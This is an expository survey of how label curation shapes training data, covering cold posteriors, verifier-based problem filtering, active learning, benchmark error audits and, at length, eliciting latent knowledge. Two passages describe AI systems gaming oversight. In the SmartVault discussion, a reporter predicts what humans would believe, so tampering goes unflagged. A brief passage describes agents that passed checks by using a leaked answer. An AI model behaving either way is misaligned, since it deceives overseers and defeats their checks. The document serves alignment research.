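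Aitchison's paper includes an agreement filter in the mathematics of learning. It deals with Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many possible settings of a network's weights instead of choosing one. Each setting θ counts in proportion to its posterior probability, which combines how well it predicts the labels (the likelihood) with how plausible it was beforehand (the prior):

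posterior ∝ (likelihood × prior)^(1/T).

The temperature T is 1 in ordinary Bayesian inference. Lowering it concentrates the average on the settings that already had the highest posterior probability. This should make predictions worse if the likelihood and prior are right, but researchers found that it often made them better. They call this the *cold posterior effect*.

Aitchison suggests that the usual likelihood is wrong for curated data because it treats a label as one person's answer. In Aitchison's model, S labelers each label every image, choosing at random if it is ambiguous, and the organizers keep only images on which all S agree. If the labelers are independent and equally skilled, the probability that an image gets through with label y is

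P(all S labelers say y | x, θ) = P(one labeler says y | x, θ)^S.

With three labelers, the logarithm of the likelihood is three times as large, so each label should count three times. Setting T to 1/3 does the same to the likelihood. (It also sharpens the prior, but for the usual bell-shaped priors, a change in their width makes up for that.)

The theory also shows that an image's passing the filter is informative, even without its label. The chance that all S labelers agree is the sum of P(one labeler says y | x, θ)^S over all classes y, which is close to 1 only if labelers strongly favor one class. A kept image is therefore evidence that the boundary between two classes doesn't run through that kind of image.

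Aitchison tested the theory in four ways:

- **Simulated data.** The best temperature fell as the number of labelers rose, roughly as 1/S. This happened only if the test data had gone through the same filter. When the test also covered the images without consensus, the best temperature stayed around 1.
- **Galaxy Zoo 2.** About 50 volunteers had classified each galaxy, so Aitchison could compare 12,500 random galaxies with the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most. Lowering the temperature changed the test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement set and by only about 20% on the random set.
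- **CIFAR-10H.** This dataset has about 50 people's labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Training on the original single labels produced a strong cold posterior effect, and training on all 50 nearly eliminated it.
- **Added noise.** Replacing some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones weakened the effect and eventually reversed it.

The Galaxy Zoo comparison is the most direct evidence, because it varies the selection and uses real labelers. The CIFAR-10H result is weaker because, as Aitchison acknowledges, using 50 labels makes the likelihood 50 times stronger, which is very similar to lowering the temperature. The noise result also fits a simpler theory that doesn't require a consensus rule. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam and Smith, 2020) argues that common priors make models expect more label noise than clean benchmarks contain.

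Noci and colleagues present the main challenge. They trained Bayesian networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, without *data augmentation* (adding altered copies of the training images). Both datasets are curated, but the best temperature was close to 1. They then used copies of a trained network as artificial labelers and kept only images on which the copies agreed. The effect appeared when they filtered both the training and test images, but not when they filtered only the training images, which matches Aitchison's simulation.

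Noci and colleagues also trained on random samples of SVHN. A random sample has gone through the same curation as the whole, so Aitchison's theory predicts the same best temperature. But the cold posterior effect appeared in the samples and was stronger in smaller ones. The prior matters more when there is less data, so they take this as a strong sign that a bad prior is causing the effect. They conclude that curation, data augmentation and a bad prior can each produce it. Aitchison had also expected several causes, and found some cold posterior effect even in the random galaxies.

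Later work has proposed more possible causes. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect always implies underfitting, meaning the model fits its data too loosely. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) left out data augmentation and found that the effect's strength depended much more on the method used to approximate the posterior than on the choice of simple prior. With so many candidates, an analyst can't infer the number of labelers who had to agree from the best temperature. The formula for which images pass a unanimous vote depends only on the assumptions about the labelers, so this dispute doesn't affect it.

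### Keeping the disagreement

A pipeline can also keep unclear examples and record how unclear they are. A *soft label* gives a probability to each class, such as 70% truck and 20% automobile, while a hard label names just one class. The soft labels in CIFAR-10H come from counting about 50 people's votes per image. But vote counts can miss annotators' doubt. If every annotator is 51% sure that an image shows a truck, they all vote "truck" and the image passes a unanimity filter.

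In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked 248 participants directly for their probabilities on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of them chosen because the CIFAR-10H annotators had disagreed about them. Participants gave the most likely class and its probability, could add a second class and its probability, and marked any classes that were definitely wrong. The researchers spread any leftover probability over the remaining classes and averaged the answers for each image.

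Soft labels from about six annotators per image were nearly as useful for training as the CIFAR-10H labels, which came from 51. Networks trained on 900 images were tested against the CIFAR-10H labels for 3,000 others, with a penalty for badly placed probabilities. The average penalty was 1.37 with the six-annotator labels, 1.33 with the CIFAR-10H labels and 2.03 with hard labels. The difference between the two kinds of soft label is well within the margin of error.

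Collins and colleagues report that each soft label took significantly more time to collect. They paid participants by the hour, so using 8.5 times fewer people doesn't mean the labels cost 8.5 times less. Soft labels also don't reveal annotators' blind spots, because annotators are confident in those answers even though they are wrong.

Having a model estimate which examples people disagree about would be cheaper, but Mickus and colleagues found low correlations between annotator disagreement and model-based measures, which is a reason for caution. Models' average uncertainty in their predictions was a worse guide to disagreement than how often they missed the annotators' most popular label, and calculating that rate requires human labels. A pipeline that used model uncertainty instead of human disagreement would therefore keep different information.

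### Programs as labelers

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts a problem, a program marks the answer right or wrong, and training makes answers that pass more likely. The program is the labeler, and developers usually keep only problems it can mark.

Mistral started with 699,000 math problems for Magistral. It removed incomplete problems and those that a rule-based program couldn't check reliably, such as proofs and problems with several parts, which left 501,000. It then filtered for difficulty and suspected errors, which left 38,000, about 5% of the original set. To filter for difficulty, Mistral had a model attempt each problem 16 times and removed those it never solved or solved too easily.

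The checking program can handle only certain forms of answer, while the model can handle only problems up to a certain difficulty. Mistral ran the difficulty filter twice because it expected its first, weaker model to discard many hard problems as unsolvable. It trained a stronger model on the problems kept in the first round, then used that model to grade the whole original set again. The hardest problems in the final mix therefore depend partly on how capable the grading model was.

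Other developers report very different retention rates. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) describes a math dataset whose filters removed proofs, duplicates and problems with long answers. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) reports how many problems remained after a strong model tried to solve them. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) notes that many computer-generated programming problems in an earlier dataset never got the test cases that a checker needs.

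| Material | Before filter | After filter | Share kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, checkable answers | 699,000 | 501,000 | 72% | *Magistral* |
| Math, difficulty and suspected errors | 501,000 | 38,000 | 8% | *Magistral* |
| Math, all filters | about 1,068,000 | 62,000 | 6% | *MiroMind-M1* |
| Problems a strong model can solve | 815,300 | 459,600 | 56% | *Closing the Data Loop* |
| Programming, test cases available | 1,656,000 | 380,000 | 23% | Lu and colleagues |
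| Computer use, voting and trial runs | about 36,500 | 32,112 | 88% | *CUA-Gym* |

The rates aren't directly comparable, since the pools differ and some had already gone through other filters.

Rules for selecting questions that a program can check are often crude. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) keeps only math problems with integer answers, because it is hard to verify that two algebraic expressions are equal. This filter also removes problems whose correct answer is "The limit does not exist". *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) removes questions that contain words such as "How" or "Explain". Taken literally, this rule also removes "How many" questions, whose answers are usually easy to check.

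Such rules can remove an easy proof and keep a very hard problem whose answer is 7. An analyst who sorted the examples only by difficulty could miss the absence of proofs, and one who noticed it might wrongly conclude that the developers' models couldn't write them. A problem's format can still be related to its difficulty. *Big-Math* (2025) left problems with several parts for future, "more difficult" versions of the dataset.

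Removing what a program can't check may also hurt the model. *OpenThoughts* (2025) removed proof-based questions from a training set of worked solutions, and performance fell by 5.6 points on average. Lu and colleagues try to bring such material back by turning it into multiple-choice questions. A language model hides an important step in a proof or textbook explanation and writes plausible wrong alternatives, so the program only has to check which option the trained model picked. The method produced over 700,000 tasks. However, these tasks ask the model to choose a step rather than write a proof, so proof writing may still be missing from the data.

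Programs have unnoticed flaws as well as known limits. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports that some automatic checks of command-line tasks passed agents that had found a leaked answer without doing the task, while others failed correct solutions because the reference answer was wrong.

Even a formally correct checker can pass a program that doesn't do what its author wanted. The verifier for the programming language Dafny, for example, proves that a program meets its written specification, but that specification may be too weak. To address this, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses a language model to assess how faithful each specification is, whether it gives away the solution, and how difficult the task is. The filter kept 196 of 677 tasks from one source, 294 of 443 from another and 50 of 62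 from a third. Training rewards were lower on a hard subset of the filtered tasks, which the paper takes as a sign that filtering made the data more difficult. Some tasks with high rewards may therefore have looked easy only because their specifications were weak.

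## When a model chooses which examples to label

Labels usually cost far more than unlabeled examples, so a developer may want to pay only for those that will improve a model most. In *active learning*, the model in training (the learner) helps choose which examples go to the labeler. A common method is *uncertainty sampling*, which Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, describe as a loop:

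1. The developer picks a few examples at random from the candidate pool, and the labeler answers them.
2. The developer trains the learner on all the labels collected so far.
3. The learner gives a probability for each possible label of every unlabeled example.
4. The developer sends the labeler the example on which the learner is least certain, then returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

On yes/no questions, an example with a 52% probability of "yes" would go to the labeler long before one with 97%. The least certain examples lie near the learner's *decision boundary*, which separates the examples it labels "yes" from those it labels "no".

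### Two sets of limits in one training set

The queries record what the learner was unsure about when it made them. The labeler can still skip some of them, so the answered examples depend on the labeler's limits as well:

s(x) = P(learner queries x) · P(labeler answers x | learner queries x).

Suppose a learner queries the 1,000-question pool and mostly picks hard questions. The labeler answers at the same rates as before.

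| Level | Queries | Answers | Share of training set | Answers ÷ questions in pool | Answers ÷ queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 20 | 19 | 13% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 2 | 40 | 36 | 25% | 18% | 90% |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 42% | 30% | 60% |
| 4 | 160 | 24 | 17% | 12% | 15% |
| 5 (hardest) | 200 | 4 | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| All | 520 | 143 | 100% | 14.3% | 27.5% |

The training set now peaks at level 3, but the learner rarely asked about level 1. An analyst who didn't know this might compare the training set with the pool and wrongly conclude that the labeler was three times as willing to answer level-3 questions as level-1 questions. Dividing by the number of queries at each level corrects for this, but it requires the query log. Even then, the labeler may look more reluctant than it is, because the questions within each level that confuse the learner may also confuse the labeler.

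The choice of queries also affects the share of wrong labels, even when the labeler is equally good. At the error rates from the original example, about 4.7% of these 143 labels would be wrong, compared with 2.2% when the labeler saw the whole pool. If the labeler had to answer every query, 31% of the labels would be wrong, compared with 18.8% for the whole pool.

### Questions the learner never asks

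A learner can also be confident and wrong, and uncertainty sampling doesn't correct that. Dasgupta and Hsu show this with four groups of examples placed along a line. From left to right, they are: "no" examples (45% of the pool), "yes" examples (5%), a mixed group whose left half is "no" and right half is "yes" (5%), and more "yes" examples (45%). The learner must pick one threshold and label everything to its right "yes".

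The best threshold lies just to the left of the small "yes" group. It mislabels only the "no" half of the mixed group, for an error rate of 2.5%. But a first random sample of ten examples has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing nothing from the small groups. In that case, the learner puts its first threshold about halfway between the two large groups, which is inside the mixed group, and every later query falls there too. Its final threshold is in the middle of the mixed group, so it labels the entire small "yes" group "no", for an error rate of 5%. More labels don't help, because the learner labels the small "yes" group "no" with high confidence and so never queries it.

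That group is missing from the training set because of a blind spot in the learner. The labeler could have answered every question about the group correctly, so an analyst would be wrong to attribute the gap to a limit of the labeler.

Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy is to sort the pool into a tree of clusters before asking for any labels. Their method labels random examples from each cluster, splits clusters with mixed labels, and gives every example the majority label of its final cluster. Because the draws within a cluster are random, every group can still be sampled. If the pool divides into m clusters whose examples nearly all share a label, the number of labels needed grows roughly in proportion to m. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) instead corrects the bias by giving the labeled examples different weights.

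### Questions that teach the learner nothing

The cluster method can waste queries in a different way. Suppose half the pool is in a cluster with 5% minority labels and the other half in a cluster with 50%. The more active version of the method samples each cluster in proportion to its size times its estimated error, so the 50% cluster gets ten times as many queries. If no further split makes that cluster purer, these queries are wasted, and random sampling would do better.

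A labeler's limits can create such a cluster. At level 5 of the example, the labeler's answers are coin flips, so a learner that looks for mixed labels would keep choosing questions whose labels teach it nothing.

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in practice in *Mind Your Outliers!*, when they tested active learning on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. A wide variety of methods failed to beat random selection across five models and four datasets. Active learning had done much better on older tasks such as topic classification, where it could cut the labels needed by a factor of ten.

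To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues examined which examples eight of the methods chose. The methods tended to choose what they call *collective outliers*, groups of examples that the models failed to learn even with labels. Some of these examples were questions about text in the image, and others were questions that required outside knowledge. Active learning became significantly more efficient as they removed such examples from the pool.

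The models of 2021 couldn't learn to read text in images from these labels, but current models often can, so these particular outliers are out of date. But uncertainty sampling still treats an example the learner hasn't learned yet the same as one it can't learn, so a training set built this way may contain many hard examples that contributed little.

### Labelers who err or decline

The simplest versions of active learning assume an ideal labeler. *Proactive Learning* (Donmez and Carbonell, 2008) lists four parts of this assumption: the labeler is never wrong, always answers, is the only one available, and charges either nothing or the same amount for every label. Proactive learning drops all four, so the learner has to choose which labeler to ask as well as which example to ask about.

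A labeler's reluctance can change which question a learner should ask. Suppose an answer to a level-5 question would be worth 10 points to the learner and an answer to a level-3 question 4 points. If the labeler answers 2% of level-5 questions and 60% of level-3 questions, the expected values are 0.2 and 2.4 points. The learner would ask the level-5 question if it considered only its own uncertainty, but the level-3 question if it also considered how often the labeler answers.

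To choose which examples to label, the learner needs an estimate of the labeler's selection rate. If it learns that the labeler skips level 5, it will stop submitting level 5 examples, and later parts of the query log will contain few refusals at that level. An analyst who reads only those parts could wrongly conclude that the learner didn't need level 5 examples, when in fact the labeler skips them.

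The learner may also have to estimate how often each labeler is wrong. *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* proposes doing this while the learner is choosing its queries. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, study a learner that can query a cheap labeler or an expensive, authoritative one. The learner explicitly models the cheap labeler's systematic errors by training a separate "difference classifier" to predict where the two labelers disagree. It needs substantially fewer expensive labels if the two agree on a constant fraction of the examples near the decision boundary. A cheap labeler who is right on 95% of the pool could therefore help little if the other 5% lies along the boundary.

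### How a skipped question can locate the boundary

In *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016), Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi prove that the questions a labeler skips can be enough to find the right answer, even if the labels themselves are worthless.

In the simplest version, examples are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true label is 1 above some unknown threshold θ* and 0 otherwise. The learner can query any example any number of times, and each time the labeler returns 0, returns 1 or abstains. The goal is to estimate θ* to within ε using as few queries as possible.

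The procedure keeps an interval that should contain θ*, starting with the whole range from 0 to 1. It repeatedly queries the points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along. Suppose the labeler answers significantly more often at the quarter point than at the midpoint. If labelers abstain more near the threshold, θ* can't lie to the left of the quarter point, because the quarter point would then be closer to it than the midpoint is, so the procedure discards the leftmost quarter. By the same reasoning, it discards the rightmost quarter if the labeler answers significantly more often at the three-quarter point than at the midpoint. It also compares the numbers of 0s and 1s at the two outer points, and uses whichever kind of evidence becomes significant first. Then it starts again on the shorter interval.

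The results Yan and colleagues can prove depend on their assumptions about the labeler. Let Δ be the distance from a query to θ*, and let f be a function with values between 0 and 1 that never decreases as Δ grows. The Õ notation leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Assumptions about abstaining | Assumptions about submitted labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never less likely closer to θ* | Wrong at most half the time | If the procedure stops, its estimate is within ε with probability at least 1 − δ/2 |
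| The same, and P(abstain) ≤ 1 − f(Δ) | P(wrong) ≤ ½(1 − CΔ^β) | With probability at least 1 − δ, at most Õ(ε^−2β / f(ε/2)) queries |
| The same as in the first row, and P(abstain) = 1 − f(Δ), where f shrinks by at least a fixed proportion whenever Δ shrinks by a third or more | Wrong at most half the time | With probability at least 1 − δ, at most Õ(1 / f(ε/2)) queries |

The bound in the last row doesn't contain β, so it doesn't depend on label quality. The labels may even be coin flips, since the procedure can rely entirely on how often the labeler abstains. If f(Δ) = Δ and β = 1, making the estimate ten times as precise takes about ten times as many queries under the last row's assumptions, but about 1,000 times as many under the middle row's. The procedure doesn't need f, C or β as inputs.

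These bounds are close to the best possible. When f(Δ) is proportional to Δ^α, with α between 0 and 2, no procedure can guarantee success with fewer than about ε^(−α) queries. Yan and colleagues also extend the results to smooth boundaries in d dimensions, where the number of queries grows by a factor of about ε^(−(d−1)/γ) and γ measures the boundary's smoothness.

They also compare abstaining with guessing. Suppose one labeler abstains with probability 1 − Δ^γ and is otherwise right, while another guesses at random with that probability instead of abstaining. (Here γ describes the labeler, not the boundary.) The learner needs about ε^−γ queries with the labeler who abstains and ε^−2γ with the one who guesses. For γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 queries versus 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

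The results depend on the labeler abstaining steadily more often as examples get closer to the boundary. If the threshold is 0.3 and the labeler abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the learner can't use abstentions to locate the threshold within that range and has to rely on the labels. Abstentions for unrelated reasons are worse because they can lead the procedure to search in the wrong place. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, but the labeler also skips most examples around 0.5 because they are children's scans. The labeler then answers more often at 0.25 than at 0.5, and the procedure may discard everything below 0.25, including the threshold.

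The proof also assumes that repeated answers to the same query are independent. A radiologist who saw the same scan 100 times would probably give the same answer each time, so a real system would need many similar examples instead of one repeated query. Distance from a boundary is also only one kind of difficulty, since a long calculation can be hard even when its answer isn't borderline.

### Keeping only what models get wrong

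Developers who want hard examples sometimes keep only the labeled examples where a model disagrees with the label. This also collects examples with wrong answers. Mistral's filter for suspected errors did roughly the reverse, which risked deleting hard problems with correct answers.

Let e be the share of wrong labels at the start, a the model's accuracy on correctly labeled items, and d the chance that the model disagrees with a wrong label. The share of wrong labels among the items kept is

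e·d / (e·d + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

Suppose 5% of 10,000 labels are wrong and the model disagrees with 90% of those. The filter keeps 450 wrong labels no matter how good the model is on the other items.

| Model's accuracy on correctly labeled items | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Share of kept items with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 450 | 9% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 450 | 19% |
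| 95% | 475 | 450 | 49% |
| 99% | 95 | 450 | 83% |

A better model makes the problem worse, because it removes more of the correctly labeled items and leaves the wrong labels. Using several models has a similar effect. If two models with 80% accuracy both have to disagree with the label, and their errors are independent, the share of wrong labels rises from 19% to 52%. In practice, models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so the actual share would be lower.

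*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes this kind of selection for Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions with answers, and the organizers rejected any question that leading models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models could not answer. Human reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates and finally to 2,500 public questions, plus a private set. Prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500 gave writers a reason to keep trying until the models failed.

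Reviewers could have caught the wrong answers, but *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that they didn't have to check the full accuracy of a written solution if that would take more than five minutes. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. The company used both human reviewers and AI analysis, and released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

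Phan and colleagues later added their own check and estimated expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole exam and 18% for biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count, so part of the gap between the two audits comes from different definitions of disagreement. Some of the disagreement may also concern ambiguous questions rather than wrong answers.

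Careful question writers could still produce these error rates. In about 19% of attempts, the models' answers didn't match the writer's. Suppose the models' answers differ from the writer's 90% of the time when the writer is wrong, and review removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate. Then wrong answers in only 3% to 6% of attempted questions would lead to wrong answers in 15% to 29% of the final exam. This is a rough estimate, because writers could make several attempts at the same question.

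Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 public questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the written explanation or the formatting, so the number of revisions overstates the number of wrong answers. Models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and by 8 to 12 points on all text-only questions. The ratio of these gains implies that the changed questions make up roughly a quarter of the text-only exam.

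Part of the gain may be circular, because some corrections could have moved the official answers toward those that models tend to produce. Zhai and colleagues used the answers of several leading models to help find faulty questions and propose repairs, although human experts made the final decisions.

Even so, the corrections made these questions look easier. Before the corrections, GPT-5.2 scored 14% on the affected questions and 33% on the full text-only set. Afterwards, it scored 52% and 43%. The other six models also did worse on these questions than on the full set before the corrections and at least slightly better afterwards, although the full set still includes the uncertain questions, which may lower scores. An analyst who measured difficulty by how often models fail would have counted many of these questions among the hardest in the exam because the exam's answers to them were wrong.

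## Why correct labels cannot separate truth from the labeler's opinion

If a developer removed every wrong label from a training set, each remaining label would be both the true answer and the labeler's answer, so a model could fit the data perfectly by learning to give either one. Christiano and colleagues built their 2021 report around this problem. They call the general task *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a model to output what it has learned about things we can't check ourselves.

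### The SmartVault

The main example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for its owners to operate, so an AI system operates it for them. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the video from the building's cameras so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video they will record next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

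A video can look good because the diamond is safe, or because someone has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to predict what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

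The simplest plan is to train the reporter only on questions that people can answer confidently. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that people can follow everything it does from the video and the list of actions. It might sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in obvious ways. The developers then hope that the reporter keeps answering truthfully when a stronger AI takes over and nobody can follow its actions. Christiano and colleagues think this could work, because the predictor already represents the situation and the most natural way to answer may be to translate that representation into words.

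The predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of places such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". The truth-reporting model finds the points where the diamond is and outputs the place that contains them. The labeler-predicting model uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

While the weak AI is in charge, both models give the same answers. But a stronger AI might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. Once the diamond is gone, the truth-reporting model answers correctly, but the labeler-predicting model answers that the diamond is still there. Owners relying on the labeler-predicting model would then approve the plan, and the system's search would favor similar plans.

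This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues alternate between proposing a training plan and looking for a plausible situation in which it fails, and they reject a plan after one clear failure. A failure counts only if the question is unambiguous, the answer is plainly wrong and the model knows better. Their example shows that training on easy questions can go wrong, but doesn't show how often it would. They say it isn't obvious which of the two models gradient descent would find. (Gradient descent is the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss.)

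### How skipping hard questions creates the tie

The two models disagree only on questions that the labeler would get wrong. The 1,000-question example has 188 of these on average. The next table shows what happens to these questions when the labeler can skip.

| Labeler's answer | Questions | Evidence in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and submitted | 513 | Both models fit |
| Wrong, and submitted | 11 | The labeler-predicting model fits better |
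| Would have been right, but skipped | 299 | None |
| Would have been wrong, but skipped | 177 | None |

None of the 188 questions has a label that favors the truth-reporting model. The labeler skipped all but 11 of them, and those 11 labels favor the model that reports the labeler's opinion. If they are deleted, every remaining label is correct and the two models fit the labels equally well. Collecting more easy questions only adds to the first row, so it doesn't break the tie.

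Any labeler's correct labels would fit both a model that reports the truth and a model that predicts what the labeler would say. To favor the truth-reporting model, a label would have to be correct on a question the labeler gets wrong, and the labeler can't supply such a label. A stronger labeling process could, but the model might then learn to predict that process instead, and Christiano and colleagues describe a possible failure of this kind for each stronger process they consider. Experiments on easy-to-hard generalization can measure whether models learn to report the truth or to predict the labeler, but only on questions where someone other than the labeler knows the answer.

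### Which model is simpler?

When two models fit the data equally well, which one training produces depends on the method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some models over others. Many researchers expect this bias to favor simpler models. Simplicity can be defined by *description length*, the number of bits needed to specify a model in a fixed code. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that at most 2^k models can have a description of k bits or fewer, so few models have short descriptions. The *minimum description length* rule selects the shortest model consistent with the data.

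Christiano used invented figures to show why this rule might favor the labeler-predicting model. Suppose a model's knowledge of the world takes a trillion bits to specify and already includes a good understanding of people. To predict the labeler, the model only has to point to the part of this knowledge that represents what a person would answer, which might take 1,000 bits. To report the truth, it needs rules for translating its internal representations into ordinary language, which might take 10,000 bits.

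If each extra bit halves a model's prior probability, the truth-reporting model starts out 2^9000 times less probable than the model that reports the labeler's opinion. No number of correct labels changes that ratio.

The 2021 report assumes instead that the reporter can't borrow the predictor's knowledge of people, and at first reaches the opposite conclusion. Under this assumption, the labeler-predicting model has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The truth-reporting model only has to locate each human concept in the predictor, which may take fewer bits. But locating these concepts takes more bits as the predictor grows more complex. For example, a reporter needs several layers of translation to count the people in a room from a description of atoms. The model of human reasoning stays the same length, so with a large enough predictor, the labeler-predicting model is shorter again.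 Christiano and colleagues also think the reporter will almost inevitably borrow the predictor's knowledge of people if developers train the two together.

Borrowing could help the truth-reporting model too. Evan Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* points out that a model of the world that includes people should contain a lot of information about language. The truth-reporting model could reuse that information, and the gap of 9,000 bits might disappear. Hubinger finds this very plausible but describes two situations in which it would fail. The model might represent people as collections of neurons, which would make it hard to extract what words mean. Or it might represent how people use language together with their mistakes, and a translator that copied this knowledge would copy the mistakes too.

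Hubinger also analyzes a training procedure that Christiano designed to close the gap. The model gets two outputs, one that reports the truth and one that predicts the labeler, which together take 11,000 bits. The procedure first fixes these outputs and half of the model's knowledge of the world, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. It then fills in the other half at random, and keeps only versions in which the two outputs agree on the training set. If just one random version in 2^10,000 contains people who use language correctly, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits. With N bits for knowledge of the world, the total is

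(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000,

the same as for the labeler-predicting model alone.

Even if this worked, it would only restore the tie. Hubinger also found ways to achieve the saving without getting the intended model. One revised version requires the outputs to agree only on questions the simulated person should be able to understand, but the simplest way to meet that requirement may be to simulate a person who understands nothing.

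Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing computation more promising than penalizing length. The truth-reporting model can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the labeler-predicting model has to compute what a person would conclude. The penalty would favor the truth-reporting model only if the training questions make this extra computation difficult enough. They also suggest comparing answers across similar situations. If a reporter reports tampering in one break-in but not in a nearly identical one where the evidence is out of view, it is probably predicting people. However, a labeler-predicting model might learn to give consistent answers.

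### Does gradient descent prefer short descriptions?

The argument from length has a problem even before we consider how networks learn, because description length depends on the language of the description. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that one could choose a programming language to fit any measure of simplicity on finite data. Changing languages can alter a length by as much as the size of a program that translates between them. Such a program can easily be longer than 9,000 bits (about 1.1 kilobytes), so a 9,000-bit advantage in one language could be a disadvantage in another.

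It is also unclear how to measure the length of a neural network. One option in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* is to count the bits needed to store the parameters. By that measure, a truth-reporting model and a labeler-predicting model with the same architecture have the same length, so the rule favors neither. The paper on weight norm argues that the standard practice of keeping a network's weights small already favors short programs very strongly. Hubinger is less sure how such a preference would behave, and notes that part of the analysis of Christiano's procedure changes if the penalty on weights is slightly different.

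*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys explanations of why large networks generalize so well. Classical learning theory has a proof connecting the simplicity of a whole class of models to generalization. The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of individual models, and no such proof exists for them.

Some experiments suggest that networks learn simple functions first, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) cites several of them as evidence for a simplicity bias. But such a bias early in training doesn't tell us which of two small additions gradient descent would find when training a huge pretrained network. The network may already be good at both translation and predicting people, and the result could depend on which ability training strengthens first. The invented figures therefore show how an advantage could arise, but not its size or even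 its direction in a real network.

### What a wrong label costs

Description length is still useful for working out how much wrong labels matter. Let K_T and K_L be the lengths of the truth-reporting and labeler-predicting models, and let P_T and P_L be the probabilities they give to each label y on its question x. After training on the whole set, the truth-reporting model's lead in bits is

lead = (K_L − K_T) + Σ log₂ [P_T(y | x) / P_L(y | x)].

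If both models give a correct label the same probability, its term in the sum is log₂ 1, or zero. Suppose instead that the label is wrong, and that the truth-reporting model gives it a probability of 1% while the labeler-predicting model gives it 99%. The term is then log₂(0.01/0.99), so the truth-reporting model loses about 6.6 bits.

If the truth-reporting model started with a lead of 1,000 bits, it would lose that lead after about 151 such errors. The roughly 11 errors among the 524 labels in the example would reduce the lead by only about 75 bits. But at the same error rate, a training set of about 7,000 labels would contain 151 errors. Adding labels increases the total penalty from errors without increasing the initial lead.

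A truth-reporting model can reduce this loss only slightly by allowing for labeling errors. If it assigns every wrong answer a probability of 2.2%, the labeler's actual error rate, each error adds less to the loss, but each correct label now adds a little, and the total falls only from 75 bits to about 71.

All these figures assume that the labeler-predicting model can predict which questions the labeler will get wrong. If the errors are random slips, it can learn only how often they happen, and a truth-reporting model that includes the same error rate fits the labels equally well. In the example, two of the expected errors come from coin flips at level 5, and without them the figure is about 62 bits.

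Many errors are partly predictable. Take the type of question that the labeler gets right only 40% of the time, and suppose the labeler-predicting model gives the wrong answer a probability of 60%. If the truth-reporting model still gives it 1%, it loses about 3 bits per question on average:

0.6 · log₂(0.6/0.01) + 0.4 · log₂(0.4/0.99) ≈ 3.0.

It would take about 331 questions of this type to use up the 1,000-bit lead.

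Skipping hard questions reduces the penalty from the labeler's errors. If the labeler had answered every question, its 188 errors would have added a penalty of about 1,246 bits if they were all predictable. Excluding the 100 wrong guesses at level 5 reduces this to about 583 bits. Skipping hard questions therefore preserves the truth-reporting model's existing lead but can't create one.

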